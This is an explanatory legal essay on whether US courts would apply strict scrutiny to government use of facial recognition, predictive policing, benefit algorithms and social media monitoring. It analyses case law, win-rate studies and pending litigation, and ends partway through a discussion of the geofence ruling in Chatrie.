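# Strict scrutiny as a test for government use of AI that affects privacy, expression or assembly

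## How courts review government action, and the AI systems at issue

Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test that courts in the United States apply to government action. The government must prove that its action serves a compelling interest, meaning an aim important enough to justify burdening a fundamental right. It must also prove that the action is narrowly tailored, meaning that it burdens no more people or conduct than necessary to achieve that aim. Courts apply the test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, laws that classify people by race, and serious burdens on rights such as voting and association.

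Judges devised strict scrutiny, which the Constitution does not mention, for rules and orders that people wrote, such as a residence requirement for welfare or a demand for a membership list. Police departments and welfare agencies now also act on the output of software. Some programs compare faces in a crowd with police photographs, while others rank city blocks by expected crime or calculate how many hours of home care a disabled person will get. Constitutional law has no separate test for such programs, so a court reviewing one starts with the same tests it would apply to any other government action.

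### Burden, level, justification

The person who sues must first show a burden, meaning a harm to a right that the Constitution protects. The court then chooses a level of review based on the right and how the government burdened it. After that, the court considers the reasons for the government's action, which the government must supply at every level except the lowest.

*Bates v. City of Little Rock*, a 1960 Supreme Court case, followed this course in a setting not far from modern surveillance. The city had ordered the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, supposedly to help enforce a license tax. People identified as members could expect threats. The Court required a compelling interest and a reasonable relationship between that interest and the names. It ruled against the city because the names had no real bearing on the tax. *Strict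 Judicial Scrutiny*, a 2007 history and critique of the test by the legal scholar Fallon, treats the case as one of the forerunners of strict scrutiny.

Much turns on the middle step, because the level decides who must prove what.

| Level of review | Who carries the proof | The aim must be | The means must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | The challenger, who must rule out every conceivable legitimate reason | Legitimate | Connect rationally to the aim |
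| Intermediate scrutiny | The government | Important | Not burden substantially more than necessary |
| Exacting scrutiny | The government | Sufficiently important | Relate substantially to the aim and be narrowly tailored to it |
| Strict scrutiny | The government | Compelling | Be narrowly tailored, in some cases the least restrictive means |

The boundaries between these standards are less clear than they appear in the table. *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (Valeska, 2026) classifies exacting scrutiny as a form of intermediate scrutiny. The table lists it separately because it governs forced disclosure of associations, where the Supreme Court required narrow tailoring in *AFP v. Bonta* (2021). Older opinions also use "exacting" loosely to mean "strict". The last cell of the table covers two wordings of the test. According to the Free Speech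 Center's *Strict Scrutiny*, the government in a speech case must show either that its policy is very narrowly tailored or that it uses the least restrictive means available. The second is harder to satisfy because a policy that reaches no further than its aim requires can still fail if a less restrictive one would have worked as well.

Courts expect the government to support its claims with evidence even under intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. Oklahoma City cited safety when it barred people from standing or sitting on many road medians, where they had been holding signs and asking drivers for money. In *McCraw v. City of Oklahoma City* (2020), one of Valeska's examples of intermediate scrutiny done carefully, a federal appeals court noted that the city could not point to a single accident involving a pedestrian on a median. The city also had not explained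 why it could not limit the ban to the most dangerous medians or the busiest hours. A police chief who says that face scanning keeps crowds safe should likewise expect a court to ask for evidence of the danger and an explanation of why a narrower use would not work.

The table does not cover every claim about AI. A person who loses benefits may argue instead that the state failed to give proper notice or a proper hearing. Courts decide that claim with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

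### The strict formula and three ways to read it

The idea that some rights deserve closer review goes back to a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The Court first used the phrase "strict scrutiny" in 1942, when it struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilizing certain repeat offenders, but it did not define the phrase. Fallon dates the modern test to the 1960s, when its parts came together in several areas of law within a few years. The requirement of precise rules came from speech cases, and the requirement of a compelling interest came from association cases. The Court combined the two in substance in *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), after South Carolina refused unemployment pay to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays. By Fallon's account, *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), which struck down one-year waiting periods for welfare, was the first majority opinion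 to use the modern test unmistakably.

Both of those cases concerned benefits, but strict scrutiny applied because the states had burdened religion and travel. Withholding money was not enough, so people challenging a benefits algorithm could not use these cases to get strict scrutiny based on the loss of benefits alone.

Strict scrutiny appealed to the justices as a compromise between two views. Hugo Black held that rights such as free speech were absolute, while Felix Frankfurter preferred to weigh them openly against the government's needs. The test presumed a law invalid but let the government overcome that presumption with a strong enough reason. The justices never settled what kind of inquiry the test required, and Fallon finds three kinds in their opinions.

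On one reading, strict scrutiny is a near-categorical ban, and the government may infringe the right only to avert a catastrophe or something close to it. Justice Antonin Scalia took this view of racial classifications by states and cities, and gave the temporary segregation of prisoners during a race riot as an example of a permissible one. On a second reading, the court weighs the harm to the right against the benefit to the public and gives the right extra weight. Fallon places *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, in this category because a somewhat less diverse class would not be a catastrophe. On a third reading, the court looks for a forbidden motive. A poor fit between the stated aim and the chosen means suggests that the real aim is different, such as hostility to a race or an opinion. But the test must involve more than finding a motive,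 because in cases on racially drawn voting districts the Court applies strict scrutiny only after it has found that race was the main purpose.

The choice among these views would matter a great deal in an AI case. Suppose the police scan every face at a march of several thousand people to find one man wanted for a stabbing. A judge who holds the near-categorical view would probably ask only whether a disaster was imminent. A judge who balances would ask how many bystanders' faces the police scanned, what happened to their data and how likely the search was to succeed. A judge looking for a bad motive would ask why the police scanned faces at this march and not at last week's football game.

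Fallon thinks justices apply different versions of strict scrutiny depending on how much they value the right at stake, rather than on the area of law. But he believes balancing is the most common version in cases where people claim a right to withhold information about their political associations, which are the cases closest to surveillance. He also argues that balancing is hard to avoid when a measure only reduces a risk, as counterterrorism measures do. Most policing software also only reduces a risk. If he is right, persuading a court to apply strict scrutiny will do less to decide a case than challengers hope.

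### How often governments win

In 1972 the legal scholar Gerald Gunther called strict scrutiny "strict in theory and fatal in fact", and generations of lawyers learned this as a description of how the test works. To check it, Winkler (2006), in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, searched for every published federal decision from 1990 through 2003 that might have applied strict scrutiny and had all of the more than 4,000 results read. He counted only final rulings on the merits, leaving out preliminary injunctions and decisions that a higher court had replaced with its own published ruling. He counted each provision separately when a case involved several. This left 459 applications of the test. Courts struck down the law in 322 of them and upheld it in 137, a survival rate of 30 percent.

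| Area of law | Applications | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Religious liberty | 73 | 59% |
| Freedom of association | 33 | 33% |
| Discrimination by race or another suspect class | 85 | 27% |
| Other fundamental rights | 46 | 24% |
| Freedom of speech | 222 | 22% |
| All areas | 459 | 30% |

Religious liberty is the outlier, and excluding it lowers the rate to 24 percent. The differences among the other four areas are small enough to be due to chance. The figure for association, the area that matters most for surveillance, is based on only 33 rulings.

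For AI systems, the breakdown by level of government may be more informative than the breakdown by right, because most American police departments are local. Courts upheld half of the federal measures, 29 percent of the state ones and 17 percent of the local ones. Winkler found no apparent relationship between a law's connection to law enforcement needs and its chances of being upheld. The test also became harder to pass over the period, with the average yearly survival rate falling from just over 40 percent in 1990–1992 to 20 percent in 2001–2003.

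These rates cover only disputes that reached a published final ruling, so they are not the odds for any given program. Winkler suspects that judges are more likely to publish an opinion when they strike a law down, which would make the test look harder to pass than it is. The count also leaves out measures that officials dropped, or never adopted, because they expected to lose.

No later count across all five areas has turned up, so the best general figure is more than twenty years old, though there are newer partial counts. Wolanek and Liu (2017), in *Applying Strict Scrutiny*, studied 264 federal religious-liberty cases from 1990 to 2015 and found that plaintiffs, nearly always suing the government, won 67 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with Winkler's for religion, which it seems to reverse, because Wolanek and Liu included preliminary rulings. Their breakdown by stage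 is more useful. Courts accepted the government's interest as compelling in 114 of the 264 cases, but accepted that the government had also used the least restrictive means in only 54 of those 114. Wolanek and Liu also looked at 45 borderline cases in which the court discussed strict scrutiny but found no substantial burden on religion. The defendant won 78 percent of those cases, compared with 26 percent where the court did find a substantial burden. The gap is a fair measure of how much the outcome depends on this first step, although some of it is to be expected, since a claimant who cannot show a burden has usually lost already.

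For the middle levels of scrutiny, Valeska collected 434 federal appeals from 2006 to 2025. Challengers won 40 percent of them, up from about 27 percent in an earlier study of 1983–2005. Under exacting scrutiny they won 8 of 17, too few cases to support a conclusion. In Winkler's set of federal appeals, the nearest comparison in his data, challengers beat the government 61 percent of the time under strict scrutiny. The gap of about twenty points is rough because the decades and the mix of cases differ, but it suggests that challengers who lose the argument for strict scrutiny are less likely to win their case, though they still can.

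The use of these levels is itself in some doubt. Vanderbilt Law School's *Shift in Use of Means End Scrutiny and Its Impact* summarizes an argument by the law professor Francesca Procaccini that the present Supreme Court is abandoning tests of aims and means in much of constitutional law. In gun cases, for instance, the Court now looks to history and tradition. In *Taming Strict Scrutiny*, Girgis (2025) says the two main complaints against the levels are that they have no basis in the Constitution's original meaning and that they leave too much to the individual judge. Girgis replies that a test built on historical analogies is also open to both complaints. The reply seems especially strong for AI, because a judge would have to decide what in the eighteenth or nineteenth century resembled a face-matching camera.

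### The three kinds of system

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Engineers train the software to produce more similar lists for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The program then compares the new template with those in a gallery, which may hold arrest photographs, driver's license pictures or a short watchlist, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold that the operator or vendor has set, the program reports a possible match, often as a ranked list for an officer to review. The program scans everyone whose face it processes this way, and it flags a person when its output singles them out for action.

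The program can make two kinds of error. A false match treats two different people as the same person. A missed match occurs when the person is in the gallery but the score falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but produces more missed ones, so whoever sets it decides which error the public will face more often. Some systems skip the threshold and always return a fixed number of top candidates, so every name on the list is wrong if the person in the picture is not in the gallery.

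The number of false matches depends as much on how many comparisons a system makes as on its accuracy. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons between strangers, a detective who searches one photograph against a gallery of a million people should expect about ten false matches. A police department that checks 20,000 marchers against a watchlist of 50 people should expect the same number, because it also makes a million comparisons.

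Facial recognition failed to identify the suspect in the killing of Brian Thompson, the insurance executive shot in Manhattan in December 2024. Hu (2025), in *Facial Recognition AI*, describes a police department with access to more than 18,000 linked cameras and a suspect who wore a hood and mask. A hostel camera caught his face, partly covered and at an angle. After police released the pictures, a customer at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania recognized him. Hu takes the case as evidence that the technology's benefits remain largely unproven. The case shows that a very large number of scans can produce no useful flag, but one search cannot establish an error rate. This search may not even count as a missed match, since software cannot find a person whose photograph is not in the gallery.

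Predictive policing software scores places or people. A place-based system divides a city into small cells and uses the dates and locations of past crime reports to estimate where the next reports will come from. Commanders then send patrols to the cells with the highest scores. A person-based system uses records such as arrests, age and past victimization to estimate how likely someone is to commit or suffer a violent crime. Both rely on data about crime that was reported or that police recorded, which is not the same as the crime that happened. Officers who patrol a cell heavily will record more crime there, and those records can raise the cell's next score.

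Errors are harder to identify in risk scores than in face recognition, where two photographs either show the same person or do not. If a score puts a man's risk of offending at one in ten and he never offends, the score was not necessarily wrong, because an accurate model would give that score to nine people who never offend for every one who does. The score's accuracy can be measured only across many people, even though police act on it against individuals.

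Some benefit systems determine how much help a person receives. A nurse or caseworker records what the person can do alone, such as eating, bathing or getting out of bed, and a formula turns the answers into a category with a set number of care hours or a set budget. One changed answer can move someone into another category and reduce their weekly hours of help. Even a formula that uses simple arithmetic and no machine learning can be opaque to the person affected, because the agency keeps it secret or never wrote down its reasons.

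Other systems look for fraud. They compare what a claimant declared with wage reports, bank data or death records, or they score claims by how closely they resemble past fraud. These systems also produce false and missed matches. A program that links records by name and birth date can attach one person's wages to another person's claim, or fail to link two records for the same person. In some programs an investigator reviews a flagged claim, while in others the agency stops payments first and the claimant has to find out why.

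## When monitoring speech, association or assembly calls for strict scrutiny

AI systems that monitor crowds or online posts are the most likely to face strict scrutiny because they affect First Amendment rights, but the level of review depends on how officials use them. If a police department runs a face-matching program at every large event, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny becomes much more likely if the department runs the program only at marches against the police. If officers use it to find and arrest an organizer because she criticized them, she has a retaliation claim, which courts evaluate under a separate test.

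### Which test applies

Strict scrutiny applies when the government singles out speech for its content. The leading case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), concerned an Arizona town's rules for outdoor signs. The town let ideological signs stay up indefinitely and political signs stay up around elections, but signs directing people to an event, such as a small church's Sunday service, had to come down within an hour of its end. The town did not object to the church's beliefs, but the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the rule for each sign depended on its message, and a harmless motive does not lower the level of review. The town lost because the signs it favored were just as ugly and distracting to drivers.

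Taken literally, *Reed* would apply to much ordinary police work. Software that searches posts for threats against a school sorts speech by content, as does a detective who reads the same posts. Courts do not demand a compelling interest for every such search. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, and prosecutors may use a person's words as evidence of a crime. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court said that a rule is not content-based just because an official must read a sign to apply it.

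A challenger has a stronger case if it can show that a program is viewpoint-based, meaning that it targets people for the opinions they express. An agency that collects only posts criticizing immigration enforcement is discriminating by viewpoint, whereas one that collects every post about immigration enforcement is selecting by topic. The Supreme Court treats viewpoint discrimination as the more serious of the two, and sometimes strikes down a viewpoint-based law without asking whether it serves a compelling interest. It did so in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), when it struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks.

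Courts review forced disclosure of associations under exacting scrutiny, which does not require the government to use the least restrictive means. The line of cases begins with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had sued to stop the NAACP from operating in the state and won a court order for its records. The group produced most of them but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. Members identified earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama argued that private citizens had done those things, not the state. The Supreme Court replied that private citizens could act against the members only after the state had forced the NAACP to name them. It reversed the fine because the names had no substantial bearing on whether the NAACP was doing business in Alabama, which was what the state said it wanted to find out.

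*NAACP v. Alabama* and the later disclosure cases, including *AFP v. Bonta*, all involved a government demand for names. Police can get names without demanding them by scanning the faces of people entering a meeting. A judge who focuses on what happens to the members should apply the same test to the scans, because the resulting list is the same, but one who thinks the violation is the compulsion itself might not. The Supreme Court has never decided this question for facial recognition.

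Intermediate scrutiny covers rules that affect speech incidentally, regardless of its content, such as a limit on noise or a camera policy for every downtown street. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) moved the boundary between intermediate and strict scrutiny. Texas required websites to check their visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, an appeals court applied rational-basis review and let most of it stand, and the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it six to three.

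The law singled out speech by its content, so strict scrutiny looked likely under *Reed*. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that adults had a right to see the material, that the law burdened them because of its content, and that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law in 2004.

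*Paxton* matters for surveillance because the burden at issue was having to identify oneself before reading something lawful. The majority gave little weight to adults' argument that this would scare them away, noting that some pornographic sites had checked ages for decades. A city that scans a march could similarly argue that it is looking for people wanted for assault, who have no right to hide, and that the burden on everyone else is only incidental. The analogy seems weak because a political march has full protection whoever attends, while the Texas law dealt with speech that has no protection when the audience is children. But after *Paxton*, government lawyers have a credible argument for the lower test that they did not have before.

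A retaliation claim instead requires the person to show that she engaged in protected speech, that officials then did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that her speech caused them to do it. Officials can still win by proving that they would have done the same thing anyway. Under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), probable cause for an arrest usually defeats the claim, whatever the officer's motive.

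A retaliation claim has no tailoring step, so the court doesn't ask whether a narrower program would have worked. That makes retaliation claims a poor tool against mass monitoring, though they suit a person who has been arrested. Software also complicates causation. If a protester gets a long airport interview because of her risk score, officials may say that anyone with that score would have been interviewed too. Her lawyer would then need to find out whether her protest posts had raised the score.

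The right of assembly adds little to the case for strict scrutiny, because courts have no separate assembly test that people scanned in a crowd could invoke. The First Amendment names the right separately, and in *De Jonge v. Oregon* (1937) the Supreme Court called it as fundamental as free speech when it reversed a man's conviction for helping to run a peaceful Communist Party meeting. Since then, however, judges have mostly treated assemblies as a kind of speech, or handled them under the right of association, which the Constitution does not mention. A march usually falls under the rules on the time, place and manner of speech, and so under intermediate scrutiny. People who assemble can still win under that standard, as in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), where the Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts because the state had not seriously tried less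 intrusive measures.

### Whether watching is a burden

All of these tests apply only when the government has burdened someone, but monitoring does not itself forbid anything. A marcher can keep marching while a camera scans her face, and a student can keep posting while an agency reads the posts. The harm they claim is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear the consequences.

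There are good reasons to doubt that fear of being monitored is enough to trigger strict scrutiny. A police officer doesn't need a compelling interest to stand on a corner during a parade and write down the names of people he recognizes. Marchers have already shown their faces to everyone on the street. In 2004 the federal appeals court for New York rejected a Ku Klux Klan group's claim to a right to demonstrate in masks, and observed that the Supreme Court had never recognized a right to hide one's appearance at a public demonstration. Fear is also hard to test in court, since it depends on a guess about what officials will do later. If fear alone counted, almost anyone could challenge almost any police program in court. That concern is part of the reasoning behind *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), where the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to Army surveillance of political activity.

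Alabama had not forbidden anyone to join the NAACP either, but the Court found a burden because exposure would drive members away. It reasoned similarly in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where a law had the post office hold foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Anyone could still get the mail, but the Court struck the law down because people, especially those with sensitive jobs, would hesitate to put such a request on record.

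The comparison with the officer on the corner also has a weakness, because he can name only the handful of people he knows, while a face-matching program can try to name everyone in the crowd and store the results. A stored list of who attended a meeting is very close to the NAACP membership list that Alabama demanded.

*Tabbaa v. Chertoff* (2007) shows that the government can win even when a court finds a burden on association. Border officers near Buffalo stopped a group of American Muslims returning from an Islamic conference in Toronto, because the government had intelligence that people with terrorist ties would attend. The officers questioned, fingerprinted and photographed them, and held some for as long as six hours. Although nobody had kept them from attending the conference, the appeals court found a significant burden on association. It required the government to show a compelling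 interest that significantly less restrictive means could not achieve, and ruled that the government had met that test.

The argument that surveillance is not a burden is most convincing when people stay anonymous, as when a camera only estimates the size of a crowd. It is much weaker once officials attach names, and weaker still if they choose whom to watch by opinion or act on what they find. A marcher would have a difficult claim if the police deleted her biometric template within seconds, but a much better one if the system flagged her and officers then questioned her about her politics.

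### The monitoring of visa holders' social media

The pending case *UAW v. State Department* raises nearly all of these issues. In October 2025 three unions, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two of its immigration agencies in federal court in Manhattan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is among their lawyers.

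In EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that officials, as part of a single program, use automated tools and AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions the administration dislikes, and publicly threaten to punish those opinions through immigration enforcement. The unions say officials have followed the threats with arrests. Their list of disfavored opinions includes hostility to American culture or institutions, what the government considers "hateful ideology", and comments that make light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

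The government has publicly disclosed much of its social media vetting. In April 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for work permits, asylum and citizenship, announced that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants. In August it extended its social media vetting to everyone seeking a benefit it has discretion to refuse. USCIS reported 12,502 individual social media checks for the 2025 fiscal year. The State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas, including those already in the country, to make their profiles public. It later expanded the vetting to skilled workers on H-1B visas.

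The role of AI is less clear. The unions point to "AI-assisted reviews" and to commercial monitoring tools that the agencies use. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the supposed program was a collection of statements and enforcement actions by different agencies using different technologies for different purposes. It added that the unions had named nobody who lost an immigration benefit because of USCIS's vetting, and that the three permanent residents in the best-known enforcement cases had not come to officials' attention through surveillance technology or a screening program.

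The unions bring four First Amendment claims, and a court would probably not review them all in the same way.

| What the unions say violates the First Amendment | Likely test | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Officials search for and punish disfavored opinions | Strict scrutiny, or invalid without further analysis | Whether opinion guided the search |
| Officials threaten noncitizens into silence | The coercion test from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), with no tailoring step | Whether people could reasonably take the statements as threats meant to suppress speech |
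| Officials require applicants to disclose accounts and make them public | Exacting scrutiny | Whether the demand closely fits an important aim |
| Union members can no longer hear from people who have gone silent | Depends on the speakers' own claims | Whether unlawful government action caused the silence |

The unions also bring three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law under which courts review agency decisions. They say that the program is arbitrary, exceeds the agencies' legal powers and violates the Constitution. A judge could rule for the unions on either of the first two claims without choosing a level of scrutiny.

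In their motion to dismiss, the government's lawyers argued that the court could not hear the case, and they did not address levels of scrutiny either. Federal law sends disputes over deportation to the immigration courts first, and the lawyers said the unions were trying to get around that system. They also said the unions lacked standing, which requires that a person who sues has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In their view, the unions had offered only survey totals and short descriptions of anonymous members, none of whom faced an imminent threat. The U.S. government (2026) repeated the jurisdiction argument in its reply brief that May.

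The surveys are the best available evidence of a chilling effect here. Among the noncitizens who responded, 264 of 320, or about 82 percent, reported that they had changed what they did on social media: 217 of 257 in the UAW, 43 of 54 in the teachers' union and 4 of 9 in the communications union. But members chose whether to answer, and the frightened ones may have been the most eager to. The UAW heard from just over 1,000 people, out of nearly a million active and retired members. The respondents were also reacting to arrests and public threats, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of monitoring. These problems matter less for standing, because a union that sues for its members needs at least one member with a real injury and does not have to prove what share of them fell silent.

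EFF (2026) replied on the unions' behalf that members did not have to wait for deportation proceedings, because viewpoint-based surveillance is an injury in itself and is always unconstitutional. That position goes further than strict scrutiny, since it would give the government no chance to justify the program. On jurisdiction, the unions' lawyers cited a 1999 Supreme Court ruling that one of the immigration provisions does not stop ordinary courts from reviewing a decision to put a suspected violator under surveillance. They also sent the judge *First Choice v. Davenport*, the Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling in a dispute over a state's demand for donor records.

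Judge Alvin Hellerstein denied the government's motion on October 1, 2026. He held that the unions could sue both for their members and for harm to themselves, and that his court had jurisdiction, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* page. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026), written by one of the unions' lawyers, fairly describes the ruling as their first major win in the case.

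The win is still preliminary. At this stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true, and the motion did not ask the judge to decide whether the program violates the First Amendment. The Clearinghouse's docket, last updated in mid-November, lists no later ruling. To get strict scrutiny on their main claim, the unions will need evidence of what officials asked the software to find. A search for links to terrorist groups would be much easier to defend than a search for criticism of Israel, even if both turned up some of the same people.

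### Related rulings on noncitizens' speech

Two other courts have ruled on the First Amendment itself. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors and a scholarly association for Middle East studies challenged the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. After a trial in Boston, Judge William Young found in September 2025 that the secretaries of state and homeland security had deliberately worked together to chill the speech of pro-Palestinian noncitizens. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens.

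The AAUP decision rested more on the government's purpose than on narrow tailoring. The evidence showed that officials chose people for their opinions, so Judge Young had little reason to ask whether a smaller campaign would have served the government just as well. In that respect, the case resembled a retaliation claim brought on behalf of many people.

The trial also showed that such a campaign needs little technology. A homeland security official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people, and that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. The list was already viewpoint-based when it reached the government, and it would remain so if an agency ran the names through a face-matching program, even one that matched every face correctly.

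In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (July 2026), Judge James Boasberg in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy that exposed noncitizens to visa denial or deportation for work on subjects such as misinformation and content moderation. Officials presented the policy as a fight against censorship. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reported that Boasberg found the coalition would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints.

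According to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*, a law firm's summary, Judge Boasberg reasoned that the policy treated speech about social media unequally, falling mainly on people who wanted platforms to moderate more. He was considering whether the policy discriminated by viewpoint, which leads to strict scrutiny or outright invalidity. The coalition had to show only that it was likely to win.

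Judge Boasberg could find a viewpoint in the policy's terms, while Judge Young needed testimony about what officials had done and why. The unions in New York may have the hardest case to prove, because some of their evidence would be search terms and software settings that the agencies control. In the other two cases, the government had attached a penalty to speech, but the unions want a court to rule against the monitoring as well as the penalties.

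Two documentary film groups brought *Doc Society v. Blinken*, an earlier challenge to social media vetting. Since 2019 the State Department has required visa applicants to list the accounts they have used on any of 20 platforms, including pseudonymous ones. The Knight Institute, whose lawyers helped bring the case, put the number of people affected at 14.7 million a year. Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the case in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) that relied on the broad discretion of Congress and the president over immigration, although exacting scrutiny had seemed the natural test for forced disclosure. An appeals court later ruled against the groups on a different ground, as Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reported. The court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that winning would cure their injuries.

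Courts can therefore apply a lower level of review in immigration cases even when the burden on speech is plain. Under *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), if the government gives a legitimate and genuine reason for keeping a foreign speaker out, courts will not weigh that reason against the free speech rights of Americans who want to hear him. The unions have a better position because they represent people who already live in the United States, and the Supreme Court recognized in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreign residents have freedom of speech. But in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Court let the government deport residents for past membership in the Communist Party. If the government relies on *Harisiades*, Judge Hellerstein will have to decide how much of that decision is still good law before he can choose a test.

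## Why most privacy claims are judged by other tests

A person who objects only that officials learned where she was or what medicine she takes usually cannot get strict scrutiny in federal court, though she might if she objects that the government monitored her speech or associations. The US Constitution has no general privacy clause. Most complaints about surveillance fall under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and the Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case about police use of force, that a specific amendment takes priority over the broader guarantee of due process.

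### Searches, warrants and less intrusive alternatives

In a Fourth Amendment case, the judge first decides whether officials conducted a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), which concerned a bugged phone booth, a search has usually meant an intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If there was no search, the government does not have to justify itself. If there was a search, it must have been reasonable, and in a criminal investigation the police generally need a warrant. A magistrate may issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe specifically what officers will search.

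The Fourth Amendment does not require the government to have a compelling interest in a search. Police with probable cause can get a warrant to search a garage for stolen bicycles. But even a very serious crime does not excuse them from getting a warrant. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to exempt murder scenes from the warrant requirement. The Fourth Amendment can therefore block a search that strict scrutiny might allow.

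The Fourth Amendment's reasonableness test is much easier for the government to pass than strict scrutiny, because a search can be reasonable even when a less intrusive method was available. In *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), an Oregon school district required student athletes to take random urine tests. A seventh grader's family argued that the district should test only students it suspected of using drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the program and said it had repeatedly refused to require the least intrusive search practicable. Justice Scalia added that "compelling" has no fixed meaning in such cases, and that the government's interest need only be important enough to justify the particular search.

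*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) involved a California police sergeant who kept exceeding the text message limit on his work pager. To find out whether the limit was too low, his department read two months of his messages, many of them personal. An appeals court ruled against the department because it could have warned him first, or let him black out the private messages. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a judge looking back can almost always imagine a less intrusive option.

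An engineer can nearly always narrow an automated search by shortening the time window, raising the match threshold or deleting nonmatches sooner. Under strict scrutiny, these alternatives would be central to the challenger's case. In a Fourth Amendment case, they may help show that a search was unreasonable, but the government can win without having used them.

### Carpenter and the Baltimore planes

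Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company such as a bank, so police can get most business records about a person without a warrant. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to turn over a week of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search because people can hardly avoid creating such records, and police can use them to retrace anyone's steps, including those of someone nobody suspected at the time.

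Three years later, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighboring states, extended *Carpenter* to surveillance of a whole city in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). During a six-month pilot program, planes photographed about 90 percent of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day, according to Yu's post for EFF. The people in the pictures were only "pixelated dots", according to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), and a three-judge panel had found no violation. The full court reversed by eight votes to seven.

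The majority reasoned that police could work out who people were from their movements as a whole. A person who appears only as a dot is easy to identify if the dot leaves the same house every morning, particularly with help from street cameras. The argument also seems to apply to face-matching systems that store templates without names, because officers can add the name later.

### Chatrie v. United States

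In *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, the police had no suspect when the search began. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint in May 2019 and left with $195,000. Officers learned little from witnesses and security footage except that he had seemed to be talking on a cell phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to produce location data for every phone inside a virtual boundary, in this case a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union. Google had the data because of Location History, an optional feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes.

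Google first gave the police anonymous data for 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each person's movements, inside and outside the circle. The officers then chose three, and Google identified them. One of them, Okello Chatrie, pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the location data, and received 141 months in prison, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

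The lower courts all allowed the evidence but agreed on little else. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably relied on a warrant. An appeals panel found that there had been no search. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on that question and affirmed in one sentence.

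Six Supreme Court justices concluded that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that Location History was even more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It placed a phone within about 20 meters, whereas the cell tower records had placed Carpenter's within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. It recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building someone was on.

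The government's main argument was that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote, Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much information the police obtain. The short time window also gave little protection, because officers could pick any two hours from a record of everything. The government also argued that users had volunteered their data by switching the feature on. Kagan answered that Google had pressed them to do so without explaining how closely it would track them, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice.

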